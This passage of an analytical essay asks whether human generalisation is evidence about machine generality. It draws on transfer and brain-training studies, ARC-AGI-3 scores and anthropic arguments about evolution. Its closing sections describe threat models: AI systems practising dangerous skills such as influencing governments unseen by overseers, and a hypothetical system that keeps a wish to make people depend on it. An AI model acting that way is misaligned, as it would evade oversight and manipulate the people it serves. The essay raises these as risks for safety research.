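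For example, suppose the effect is the square of the dose divided by 100, and people practise on doses from 30 to 70. The effect is 36 at a dose of 60 and 49 at 70. At a dose of 90, the correct answer is 81. A learner that can only recall the most similar case will predict 49, and one that extends a straight line through the cases at 60 and 70 will predict 75.

Thalmann and Schulz count the study as evidence both for and against human generalisation. People's predictions outside the familiar range were well above chance and much better than recall alone would allow. But when the true rule was a curve, people often seemed to replace it with something like a straight line. They also learn straight-line rules faster than curved ones.

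In a more recent experiment, Jagadish and colleagues (2023) found a clear case of people performing well immediately on a new task. Participants learned which keys gave the largest rewards. In one task the rewards rose steadily from key to key, and in another they went up and down in a regular pattern. The researchers then added the two patterns together. Participants had never practised the combination, but Thalmann and Schulz report that they were remarkably accurate on the first trial.

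This result passes the test in Claim 1 if a combination of two known patterns counts as a new domain. Most people would doubt that it does, because the screen, the keys and the aim were all the same. The experiment shows that people can combine parts they have already learned. That ability could help a person with many new subjects if most new subjects are largely made of old parts. The results for converging rays suggest that the difficulty is then recognising which parts to use.

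Thalmann and Schulz write that when the features that matter in a task change, people find it hard to stop paying attention to the ones that used to matter. If the task is complicated enough, people may need thousands of examples with feedback, or they may settle on a simple but wrong rule.

### Brain training

If people had a single all-purpose ability that practice could strengthen, memory or attention exercises should make them better at nearly everything. Companies have sold brain-training games on this basis. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2019) examined the evidence with a second-order meta-analysis, which combines earlier meta-analyses, each covering many experiments.

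Sala and colleagues first looked at training in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The training improved performance on other memory tasks, which is near transfer, but had little or no effect on reasoning, language and mental speed. They then added programmes based on music, chess, video games and games that involve physical exercise, which gave them 233 results on far transfer.

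Such training can look more useful than it is, because people who know they are receiving a treatment may try harder on the final test, and researchers are less likely to publish an experiment that found no effect. After correcting for both, Sala and colleagues estimated the average far-transfer effect to be zero. They also found no real variation around the average, so there was no sign that any particular kind of programme worked, or that training worked for children but not for adults.

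Fernand Gobet and Sala reached the same conclusion in a later review, *Cognitive Training* (2023). Thalmann and Schulz are more pessimistic. They cite an experiment in which people improved greatly at one working-memory task but did not improve on very similar ones. They find this somewhat surprising because people with good working memories also tend to reason well, but as with *g*, a correlation between scores is not evidence of transfer.

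These results count heavily against the version of the existence proof in which practice at anything demanding makes a person better at everything. They are less of a problem for the version in which people learn each new subject well because of how the brain works to begin with. A child can be good at learning both chess and mathematics even if chess lessons don't improve the child's mathematics.

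### A year of school

Schooling is the main exception to the discouraging record of training. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants. Children with high scores tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of schooling. They used studies that avoided this problem in three ways.

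| Comparison | Average gain per extra year of school |
|---|---|
| People with the same earlier test score who stayed in school for different lengths of time | 1.2 IQ points |
| People before and after a change in the law that kept pupils in school longer | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

The last figure is the largest, perhaps because those studies tested children who were still at school and had just learned the material. The first two come mostly from people tested years later, so they are better evidence of a lasting effect. Multiplying any of these figures by twelve years of school would be unwise because nobody knows whether each extra year adds as much as the one before.

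IQ scores can rise without a gain in general ability. Schools teach vocabulary, arithmetic and the habit of sitting still to answer unfamiliar questions, all of which help on intelligence tests. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) analysed data from about 1,100 Scots who had taken tests at 11 and again at about 70, and found that education seemed to have improved particular skills rather than *g*, the factor that the tests have in common. If so, schooling transfers widely because it teaches skills that are useful in many places, such as reading, rather than because it improves general ability.

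This matters less to a defender of human generality than it might seem, because reading helps a person learn most other subjects whether or not it has made her more intelligent. But she is a worse example of a learner who reaches new domains alone, since other people spent years teaching her to read.

### Whether these studies test the right thing

Defenders of the existence proof can reply that most of this evidence doesn't measure the ability to learn, which is what their argument is about. Experiments on transfer usually train adults for a few minutes or a few weeks, then look for improvement on other tasks. The participants could already learn before the experiment, and they still can afterwards. On this view, finding that memory games don't improve reasoning doesn't show that people can learn only in a narrow range of domains.

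The difference in scale supports the reply. A typical training programme lasts perhaps 20 hours, and a school year about 1,000. If a school year raises IQ by 1 to 5 points and the gain is proportional to the time, 20 hours would raise it by 0.02 to 0.1 points. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a trial would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even the larger gain. Brain training could therefore raise IQ as much per hour as schooling does without any study having detected it. This calculation generously assumes that an hour of memory games is worth an hour of school.

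The reply is also right about learning efficiency. Suppose one learner masters any subject in 100 hours but gets no benefit from what she has learned before, while another needs 5,000 hours for his first subject and 1,000 for each one after that. He saves 80 per cent and she saves nothing, yet she will be good at far more things by the end of her life. Studies of transfer measure savings, so he would rank first in them, even though she is the better learner by Sutskever's standard, the speed of learning.

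But the reply is weaker against some of the evidence. Sala and colleagues included children as well as adults and found no effect in either. The babies in Adolph's studies were learning all day, at an age when people are supposed to learn most readily, and they took as long to learn caution in the second posture as in the first. The inexperienced Aché hunters had thirteen months to learn. These cases are at least partly about learning itself, and people didn't learn a new skill strikingly fast in any of them.

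Anyone who replies that transfer is beside the point can no longer rely on the literal wording of Claim 1. Good performance without practice has only two possible sources, transfer from earlier learning and whatever the learner was born with. In the video game experiment, players did far worse when they couldn't use what they already knew.

The studies also bear slightly on the supposed core of general intelligence. If the core is a method of thought that people refine through use, chess and memory training should refine it a little, and tests of far transfer should show some improvement. If evolution fixed the core, the training results are what we would expect, but they provide no evidence that the core exists. Adolph's separate control systems are harder to fit with a single structure behind all competence. However, balance may be a poor test for such a structure, since many animals that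 can't do mathematics balance better than humans do.

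## Humans and AI systems on the same unfamiliar tasks

Studies of hunters and babies can't show whether people handle new tasks better than machines, because only people took part. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, makes unfamiliar tasks and tests both members of the public and AI systems on them. When Sutskever said in November 2025 that AI models generalise much worse than people, the foundation's results supported him. By the autumn of 2026, its results no longer supported that claim, at least for the best models on one kind of task.

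### Every puzzle solved, but not by everyone

The foundation's tests grew out of ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every hollow shape with yellow. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced harder puzzles in the same format, which often need several steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 for an original puzzle.

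The foundation designs every version of its test to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). More than 400 people with no special training tried the new puzzles. At least two people solved each puzzle, but the participants averaged only 60 per cent. Both figures can be right because different people can solve different puzzles. Suppose Ann solves puzzles 1 and 2, Ben solves 2 and 3, and Carla solves 1 and 3. Every puzzle then has two solvers, but each person scores only 67 per cent.

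An AI model takes the whole test alone, so the average person's score of 60 per cent is the fairer standard. The winner of the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 90.4 per cent for Anthropic's model of that name.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell, but nobody explains what these do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player should have learned so far.

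The designers tried to limit the prior knowledge a player could use. The games rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or pictures of keys and flowers, so they lack many of the cues that made Dubey and colleagues' original game easy for people.

The foundation also wanted the games to differ from one another. Its practical test was whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This test is weaker than it sounds. If the shortest program for each game is 100 lines long, a program for both needs at least 100 lines, so the pair fails only if the second game needs no extra code. A second game that needed ten extra lines would pass, although Chollet's own formula for generalisation difficulty would put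 it very close to the first.

The human testers were members of the public who came to a centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, and a typical attempt lasted between seven and eight minutes.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls people "our only proof point of general intelligence" and says that humans can solve all the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this means that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each game. ARC Prize revised or dropped the games that failed this condition, so its selection guaranteed a human score of 100 per cent. If it had kept only the games that at least two AI models could finish, AI would also have scored 100 per cent.

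Individuals did much worse. The foundation published results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones it uses for official scores. People finished a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did.

### How the scoring works

A system that finishes every level can still get a low score, because the score depends on how many actions it uses. For each level,

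level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the median number among people who completed that level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. In practice, the foundation stops a system after five times the human number. Later levels count for more, and a system can earn slightly over 100 per cent on a level to make up for a poor result on another.

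The squaring makes progress look more sudden. A system that finished everything with twice as many actions as a human would score 25 per cent, and halving its actions would raise its score to 100.

People who got stuck on a level don't affect h. In one public game only two of the twelve players reached the end, so the human baseline for its last level comes from those two. The baseline is therefore better than an average player's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in making people look worse, but the estimate is plausible given how many attempts failed.

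### The scores in 2026

The best models could barely play the games in the spring. By November, several companies had models scoring close to 100 per cent. The table gives results from the private games, mostly as listed in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
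| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter set-up | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The October and November entries don't specify a set-up. The same list gives GPT-6's score as 99.95 per cent, which matches its Provider Adapter result, so the later scores may also come from that set-up.

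ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard set-up uses the same interface for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features a company built for its own model. For Astra, these features keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations into summaries.

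A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only a few written notes would also play badly. The Provider Adapter is therefore probably better for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The Standard set-up is better for comparing models with one another.

### Whether the set-up produced the result

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the set-up mattered more than the reasoning. (A harness is the software that connects a model to the game.) Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter set-up with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard set-up. TNW also points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the two models used different set-ups.

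TNW is right about that comparison, but its title overstates the point. Even when both models used the standard interface, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent. OpenAI found that similar memory features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. With comparable help, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the harder private games, so most of the difference between their scores must come from the models themselves.

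Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that researchers warned that Astra's records relied on heavy prompt optimisation. But ARC Prize mentions only preserved reasoning and summaries in its description of the adapter, and neither gives a model instructions for playing.

Other systems around a model do contain such advice, and their results show how engineering for particular games affects scores. Researchers at Duke University built one such system while they had access to only three public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the system raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from zero to 97.1 per cent. On another game, the same model scored zero with or without it. If Astra's score came from this kind of help, we would expect a similar mix of successes and failures, not success on nearly everything.

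### Practice on similar games

A developer can also prepare a model for a test by training it on similar tasks. The foundation suspects that this happened with the earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers without being told that they came from ARC or that the numbers stood for colours. In its reasoning, it still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC gives them.

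A company can prepare a model for the private puzzles without having seen them. It can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles of the same kind, check the answers by computer, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. Such a model may do well on a new puzzle because it has practised so many similar ones. The foundation tried to make this harder in ARC-AGI-3 by publishing few games and giving the private ones mostly different rules. But a company could still generate thousands of small games on coloured grids, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to see whether it did.

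Two models that did well on the older ARC puzzles did poorly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. A month earlier, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Practice on puzzles would explain the gap, but so would weak memory or exploration, which the puzzles barely test. A model with a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 might likewise do poorly on the next kind of test.

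The way models play offers some evidence of wider generalisation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 attempts by two models that scored below 1 per cent. The models kept mistaking new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Breakout and Sokoban, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game with a false theory of what a click did, then failed the second level because it kept the theory. Astra instead described each game's objects, positions and rules in a compact notation that it made up as it played. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 similarly wrote equations for reflections.

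This looks more like working out a new game than remembering an old one, though practice on similar games could have taught Astra to describe games this way. The 135 games also don't cover many domains in the ordinary sense. Their rules and goals differ, but they all use the same sort of board and controls, and no two are as different as tax law and surgery.

### People who grew up with games

We can ask the same question about the human testers. The foundation didn't select them for experience with puzzles, but adults in San Francisco have probably played a few video games. They know that pressing a keyboard key may move something on the screen, that levels get harder, and that a shrinking bar often means time is running out. Designers can't remove this knowledge by leaving out pictures of keys.

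The testers also got practice during the session, because each attempted about nine games. By the last one, they had learned that the first level is a sort of tutorial and that the rules build on one another. The Standard set-up, by contrast, lets a model keep notes only within a single game. Comparing people's first game with their ninth, or keen gamers with people who never play, would help to show how much of the human result comes from practice with the format.

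The *ARC-AGI-3* paper claims that AI reasoning depends on domain knowledge and that human reasoning does not. That is hard to accept, given how badly people did at Dubey and colleagues' game without familiar cues. People and models both seem to rely heavily on what they already know, and any difference is one of degree.

### Counting actions

In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels. On average it used 51.7 per cent fewer, or about 19 actions if the median person needed 40. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games, because it thought a machine would need far more exploration. It observed that once the best models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do.

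This is a direct measure of learning efficiency, because all the exploration counts. It is fairer than comparing a chess program's hours with a person's, since both players start the same game with no instructions. But it favours models in one respect, because thinking doesn't affect the score and a model can consider a great many possibilities before it moves. The human testers earned $5 for finishing and had about 20 minutes per game, so they had little reason to avoid unnecessary key presses. They would probably have used fewer actions if each one had cost them money.

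Other differences favour people. A tester sees a coloured picture, whereas a model usually receives the board as text, with 4,096 cells to keep track of. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines scores on these games. The foundation disagrees, citing the Duke result, in which Opus 4.6 played one game well through the usual text interface once it had the right strategy. This shows that perception doesn't prevent success in every game, but a good strategy could also make the board easier to interpret. Few people would do well if they had to play from pages of numbers, so some of the enormous human lead in March may have come from seeing the board as a picture.

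People are still far cheaper than AI systems on these games. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses, and estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

Small, specialised systems can also do better than general ones on this kind of test. In a 2025 preview with three hidden games, the winning entry was a fairly simple neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58 per cent, more than twenty times the best general models' score on the full test the following March, though the games were different. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) treated the 12.58 per cent as evidence that AI lacked the autonomous learning central to human intelligence. That was a fair reading of the scores then available but is now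 out of date.

### Sutskever's claim a year later

Part of Sutskever's claim that models generalise much worse than people is that they adapt badly to unfamiliar situations. On ARC-AGI-3, this was true of every leading model in March 2026, when people could finish games that the models could hardly start. By September it was no longer true of the best models, but other current models still do far worse than people, including Grok 4.7, which scored 10.05 per cent.

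ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not proof of artificial general intelligence. The games are closed worlds in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each has a definite way to win. Running a business or moving to a foreign country has neither feature. Results in the games therefore don't establish how well a successful model, or the many human testers who failed, would adapt to those situations.

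The second idea is that models need far more training than people to become capable in the first place, like the student who practises programming for 10,000 hours. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, because it measures only what happens after the game starts. A person who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 150 million by the age of 20. A model that trains on 15 trillion words gets about 100,000 times as many. Most of those words have nothing to do with moving coloured blocks, and the person also has two decades of sight and touch, and whatever evolution supplied. Even so, the gap is so large that people probably still learn more from less training.

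If Astra's developers trained it on thousands of similar games, its efficiency is what we would expect of Sutskever's first student, who has practised everything that might come up. If they didn't, Astra is a good example of a machine adapting to new tasks at least as quickly as a person does. We can't tell from the scores alone which is true. But people no longer stand out on the tasks that the foundation designed to be easy for them and hard for AI.

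## What the human case implies for machines and for alignment

If humans do generalise far, somebody might conclude that a mind as general as ours is possible, that engineers can build one, that their current methods will lead to it, or that this will happen soon. Each conclusion assumes the ones before it, so each is less certain than the last. Suppose a person is 99 per cent sure that such a mind is possible, 95 per cent sure that engineers could build it if so, and 50 per cent sure of each further step given the previous one. Her estimate of the chance that current methods will succeed soon should then be about 24 per cent (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5).

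The human case proves only that a mind as general as a human's is possible. Engineers could probably build one, since a brain is a physical object. But the human case is weak evidence about present methods, because neither evolution nor childhood is much like training a language model. It is also no evidence that success will come soon. Humans were just as general in 1826, and anyone who had cited them then to predict thinking machines within ten years would have been wrong.

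Some critics dispute even the claim that engineers can build such a mind. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe people as complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. Their opponents often cite the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a computer could in theory simulate any physical process, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reject this reply, arguing that nobody will build the models a machine would need in open-ended, "non-ergodic" surroundings, where past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones. A country's history, for example, happens only once, so we can't estimate odds from it as we can from repeated throws of a die.

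People get by in the same surroundings with very imperfect models of them. A machine wouldn't need better models or a detailed copy of a brain, just as an aircraft doesn't need feathers. The objection therefore seems to hold only if brains do something that no machine can even approximate, which is a much stronger claim than that brains are complicated.

### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

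Some writers think the human case suggests that people can build intelligent machines, not only that such machines are possible. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence with flight, noting that birds, bats and insects flew long before people did. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, people can probably produce artificial intelligence before long.

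Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument that machine intelligence is feasible because evolution produced human intelligence. One is that the problem can't be extremely difficult if a blind process solved it. The other is that engineers could rerun evolution on fast enough computers. Both assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck, which the existence of humans can't establish.

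Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000 of them, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved. The fact that it evolved on Earth therefore doesn't show how likely it was to evolve, just as you can't learn a lottery's odds by asking only the winners whether they won.

Human existence still proves that a mind like ours is possible, even if it arose by luck. But this selection effect weakens the inference that engineers are likely to find such a mind. A commenter on the post by Vika and colleagues wanted Claim 1 to address that likelihood, which human existence can't establish by itself.

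### Partial replies from anthropics and from the evolutionary record

One reply is that our own existence is evidence for theories on which observers are common. Shulman and Bostrom explain this idea, the self-indication assumption, with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand in rooms 1 to 1,000. Under this assumption, someone who wakes in a room should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. If she then learns she is in one of the first ten rooms, she should think heads and tails equally likely again.

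Under the rival self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random member of whatever group of observers exists. She starts with even odds. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1 per cent are. Discovering that she is in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

The self-indication assumption almost rules out the possibility that intelligence is very hard to evolve. Someone who started with even odds would conclude, before considering any fossil evidence, that easy evolution is about 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this may seem objectionable. Under the same assumption, anyone who gives a nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists.

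On the self-sampling assumption, people have to look at the evolutionary record for features that observers didn't need in order to exist, such as intelligence outside our own line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and use tools. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without being trained to. Such cases suggest that evolution can get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals without extraordinary luck.

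Octopuses and crows provide less evidence about how likely neurons were to evolve, or how likely animal intelligence is to reach the human level. Octopuses, crows and humans all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so neurons might still have been a fluke. No other line has reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented this by taking over the planet first. A crow's way of thinking also might not scale up, just as a chess program's doesn't.

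The timing of evolution provides another clue. Shulman and Bostrom call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n such steps in time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Suppose that a planet is habitable for 5.5 billion years, and that intelligence appears with 1.1 billion years to spare. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it evolves at least that early is

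(4.4 / 5.5)^n

This is 80 per cent for one hard step, 21 per cent for seven and about 1 per cent for twenty. Earth's history therefore probably contained a few hard steps rather than dozens. The calculation limits the number of steps but not how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks that somebody has an hour to pick by trial and error. In the rare cases where the person opens them all in time, even a lock that normally takes a million years will have taken well under an hour.

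Humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, a very small part of Earth's history ago. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has probably occurred since then. This mildly supports Yudkowsky's idea that humans owe their range to a simple addition to the ape brain.

Rerunning evolution looks impractical. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating the nervous systems of a billion years of animals within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second. The fastest computer of the time performed 10^16. At the rate of progress they cite, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, a century would raise that to about 10^31, barely reaching the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the development of immune systems, but nobody knows whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

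Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument without destroying it. That seems right, but the argument is about how hard intelligence is to produce in general. It doesn't show that training a neural network on text or games will produce the kind of intelligence that evolution did.

Also, the selection effect applies only to how the human brain arose. Billions of babies have started with such a brain, and most have learned to speak, use tools and live in places their ancestors never saw, so broad learning is reliable given the right starting point. Engineers still have to find a starting point that works, and they can't infer from human success how rare such starting points are.

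### Whether learning from human data is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a machine could have it in principle. They deny that anybody can produce such a machine in practice by training it on data. They claim to have proved this, and conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" rather than anything like human minds.

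Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, with no errors in the data, and she can use any method of machine learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of limited length that chooses behaviour a human might choose. It only has to satisfy

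P(behaviour is human-like) ≥ chance + ε(n)

where n measures how much information it takes to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours and people might choose any of five. A random choice is human-like 5 per cent of the time, so with a margin of 1/n and n equal to 100, the program needs to be right only 6 per cent of the time.

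van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the work grows too fast with the size of the problem for any realistic computer. If adding one to n doubles the work, for example, a task that takes a second when n is 30 will take 34 years when n is 60 and about 37 billion years when n is 90.

The proof relies on a different problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. Every item in a set of data is labelled 0 or 1. Either a short program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. If Dr Ingenia had a method that always learned successfully, she could run it on these data and check whether the result beat a coin toss. That would solve the intractable problem, so no such method can exist.

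Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof applies her method to arbitrary data. Human behaviour is much more orderly. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess. A method could therefore fail on arbitrary data and still learn human behaviour.

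Guerzhoy points out that if the proof worked, it would also show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which they do well, or even to tell dark images from bright ones. The mistake is to infer that a particular problem is hard from a result about the hardest possible problems, much as people do when they misuse the No Free Lunch theorem.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like behaviour is learnable. He says a better proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for some learning methods suiting some kinds of data, as certain neural networks suit images. Someone might also try to repair the proof with cases where people perform computations nobody can predict, such as encrypting a message with a secret key, but an AI system that couldn't guess the key could still be a good surgeon or a dangerous hacker.

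Children learn to behave like humans from far less data than Dr Ingenia has, so the task can't be intractable for every learner. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children inherit a brain that evolution prepared for this, and that evolution may have needed enormous luck to find it. Because of the selection effect, human existence can't refute that reply. But engineers don't need the same luck if they can find a suitable starting point another way, and the theorem doesn't show that they can't.

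Claim 1 also doesn't require human-like behaviour. A system could become good at domains nobody trained it in while making choices no human would make, so even a correct proof about imitating people might not refute Claim 1.

### What each reading of Claim 1 does to the sharp left turn

If fast learning is enough for Claim 1, the objection about big game doesn't defeat the claim. But an AI system that resembled the hunter of larvae would start out bad at a new domain and have to practise, make mistakes and improve, and its overseers might notice.

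How much warning people got would depend on the domain. A thousand copies of an AI system could get through the Aché novices' 345 hours of practice in 21 minutes if they divided the work and shared everything they learned. Practice at writing software could be nearly as quick, and much of it could go unobserved. Practice at growing viruses or influencing a government would be slower, because cells take time to grow and officials take time to respond.

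If Claim 1 requires immediate performance, a system could succeed at something dangerous on its first attempt, with no earlier practice for anyone to notice. This is the more alarming reading, but humans are weak evidence for it because they usually do badly on their first day. Anyone who believes it needs other evidence, such as how well AI systems do on their own first attempts.

The two readings also give different reasons why humans might fail to intervene. With immediate performance, they fail because they don't see the danger coming, whereas with fast learning they may see it but not work out in time how to keep the system aligned. Noticing the danger helps only if somebody knows how to respond or is willing to switch the system off.

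A sudden transition is possible on either reading. Vika and colleagues suggest that one could happen when many abilities depend on a single missing skill. Suppose a task has five parts, and a system succeeds at four of them 90 per cent of the time but at the fifth only 1 per cent of the time. It will complete the whole task in about 0.7 per cent of attempts. If it becomes as good at the fifth part as at the others, that rises to 59 per cent. Hundreds of tasks might require the same skill, and the system could then improve at all of them together by learning it.

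Steven Byrnes points out that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains as they had 100,000 years ago, and that no outside intelligence gave them bigger brains or better lessons. He uses the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which AI systems begin to learn in this way, by producing ideas, rejecting the bad ones and building on the rest without limit. In early 2025, he thought publicly available models didn't yet do this to any significant degree, since people were still providing the new data and training methods behind each improvement.

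Byrnes thinks the change may take a couple of years rather than happen overnight, and that people will probably waste that time. This fits the fast-learning reading, and human history suggests why even a slow change can be too fast for an overseer. A hundred thousand years is about 5,000 human generations, which is a short time for natural selection. A company that trained a new model every six months would get only four attempts to correct its methods in two years, although, unlike natural selection, it could see what was happening and stop.

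### Whether people are also evidence about values

Soares used humans both as an example of ability and as a warning about values, since evolution selected people for reproduction and they invented contraception. In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that researchers should instead look at how each person acquires values during life. Evolution produced humans only once, but billions of people have acquired values, and researchers can study how that happens.

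The genome can't contain a picture of a particular child's mother, but most children come to love their mothers. Somehow, fairly simple rewards and a brain that learns produce a lasting concern for somebody in the outside world. Turner and Pope think that anyone who wants to give an AI system good values should try to understand this process.

Parents who love their children prove that a general learner can come to care about others, but not that training an AI system is likely to produce such care. People inherit social feelings that evolved over millions of years of group living, and even so, some grow up with very little concern for anyone else. An AI system wouldn't have those feelings unless its training supplied something similar.

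The human case is as discouraging as Soares suggests if developers are like evolution, but mixed if they are more like the brain's reward system. A woman may know that heroin would give her intense pleasure and refuse it because of her children. That suggests a learner needn't become obsessed with its rewards, which is reassuring. But it also means that whoever designs the rewards may not get the values they intended.

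In his review, Byrnes contrasts the hope that alignment generalises further than capabilities with the fear that capabilities generalise further. Optimists say that a system that sincerely wants to be helpful can act on that motive in a vast range of situations, much as an honest person can be honest in a new job. Pessimists ask whether the motive would survive as the system kept learning and changed its ideas about the world. Byrnes thinks that evidence from models that don't learn in an open-ended way can't settle the question.

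One reader of the review suggested that values generalise well when people hold them as concepts, and badly when they depend on the senses. Someone who values fairness can apply it to a technology that didn't exist when she was a child. A liking for sweetness once led our ancestors to ripe fruit, but now leads people to diet cola. If the reader is right, developers should try to attach a system's goals to concepts it has already learned, not just reward behaviour that looks good. Pessimists still worry that a system's concept of fairness might change as it learned more.

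A discussion on LessWrong began with the complaint that many alignment plans include a step of "magic" generalisation, in which developers train a system on cases that people can check and then hope it will behave well in cases they can't. Someone asked whether humans would also fail badly if pushed far enough outside their domain, or whether they have some special ingredient that lets them generalise from little data.

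Another participant answered that there probably is such an ingredient, but that by default it improves capabilities without a matching improvement in alignment. Suppose a system has learned the false rule that answers to problems about logarithms nearly always start with 2. If it uses the rule to design a bridge, its calculations will contradict one another or the simulated bridge will collapse, and it can trace the mistake. Now suppose training has also given it a mixture of kindness and a wish to make people depend on it. It may notice the second desire, but it will judge that desire by the values it already has, and keeping it will cause no similar failure.

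The participant found the same difference in people. Adrenaline helped our ancestors escape tigers but can ruin a mathematics exam, so students learn to calm themselves. Couples who use contraception, by contrast, feel no need to correct their desires.

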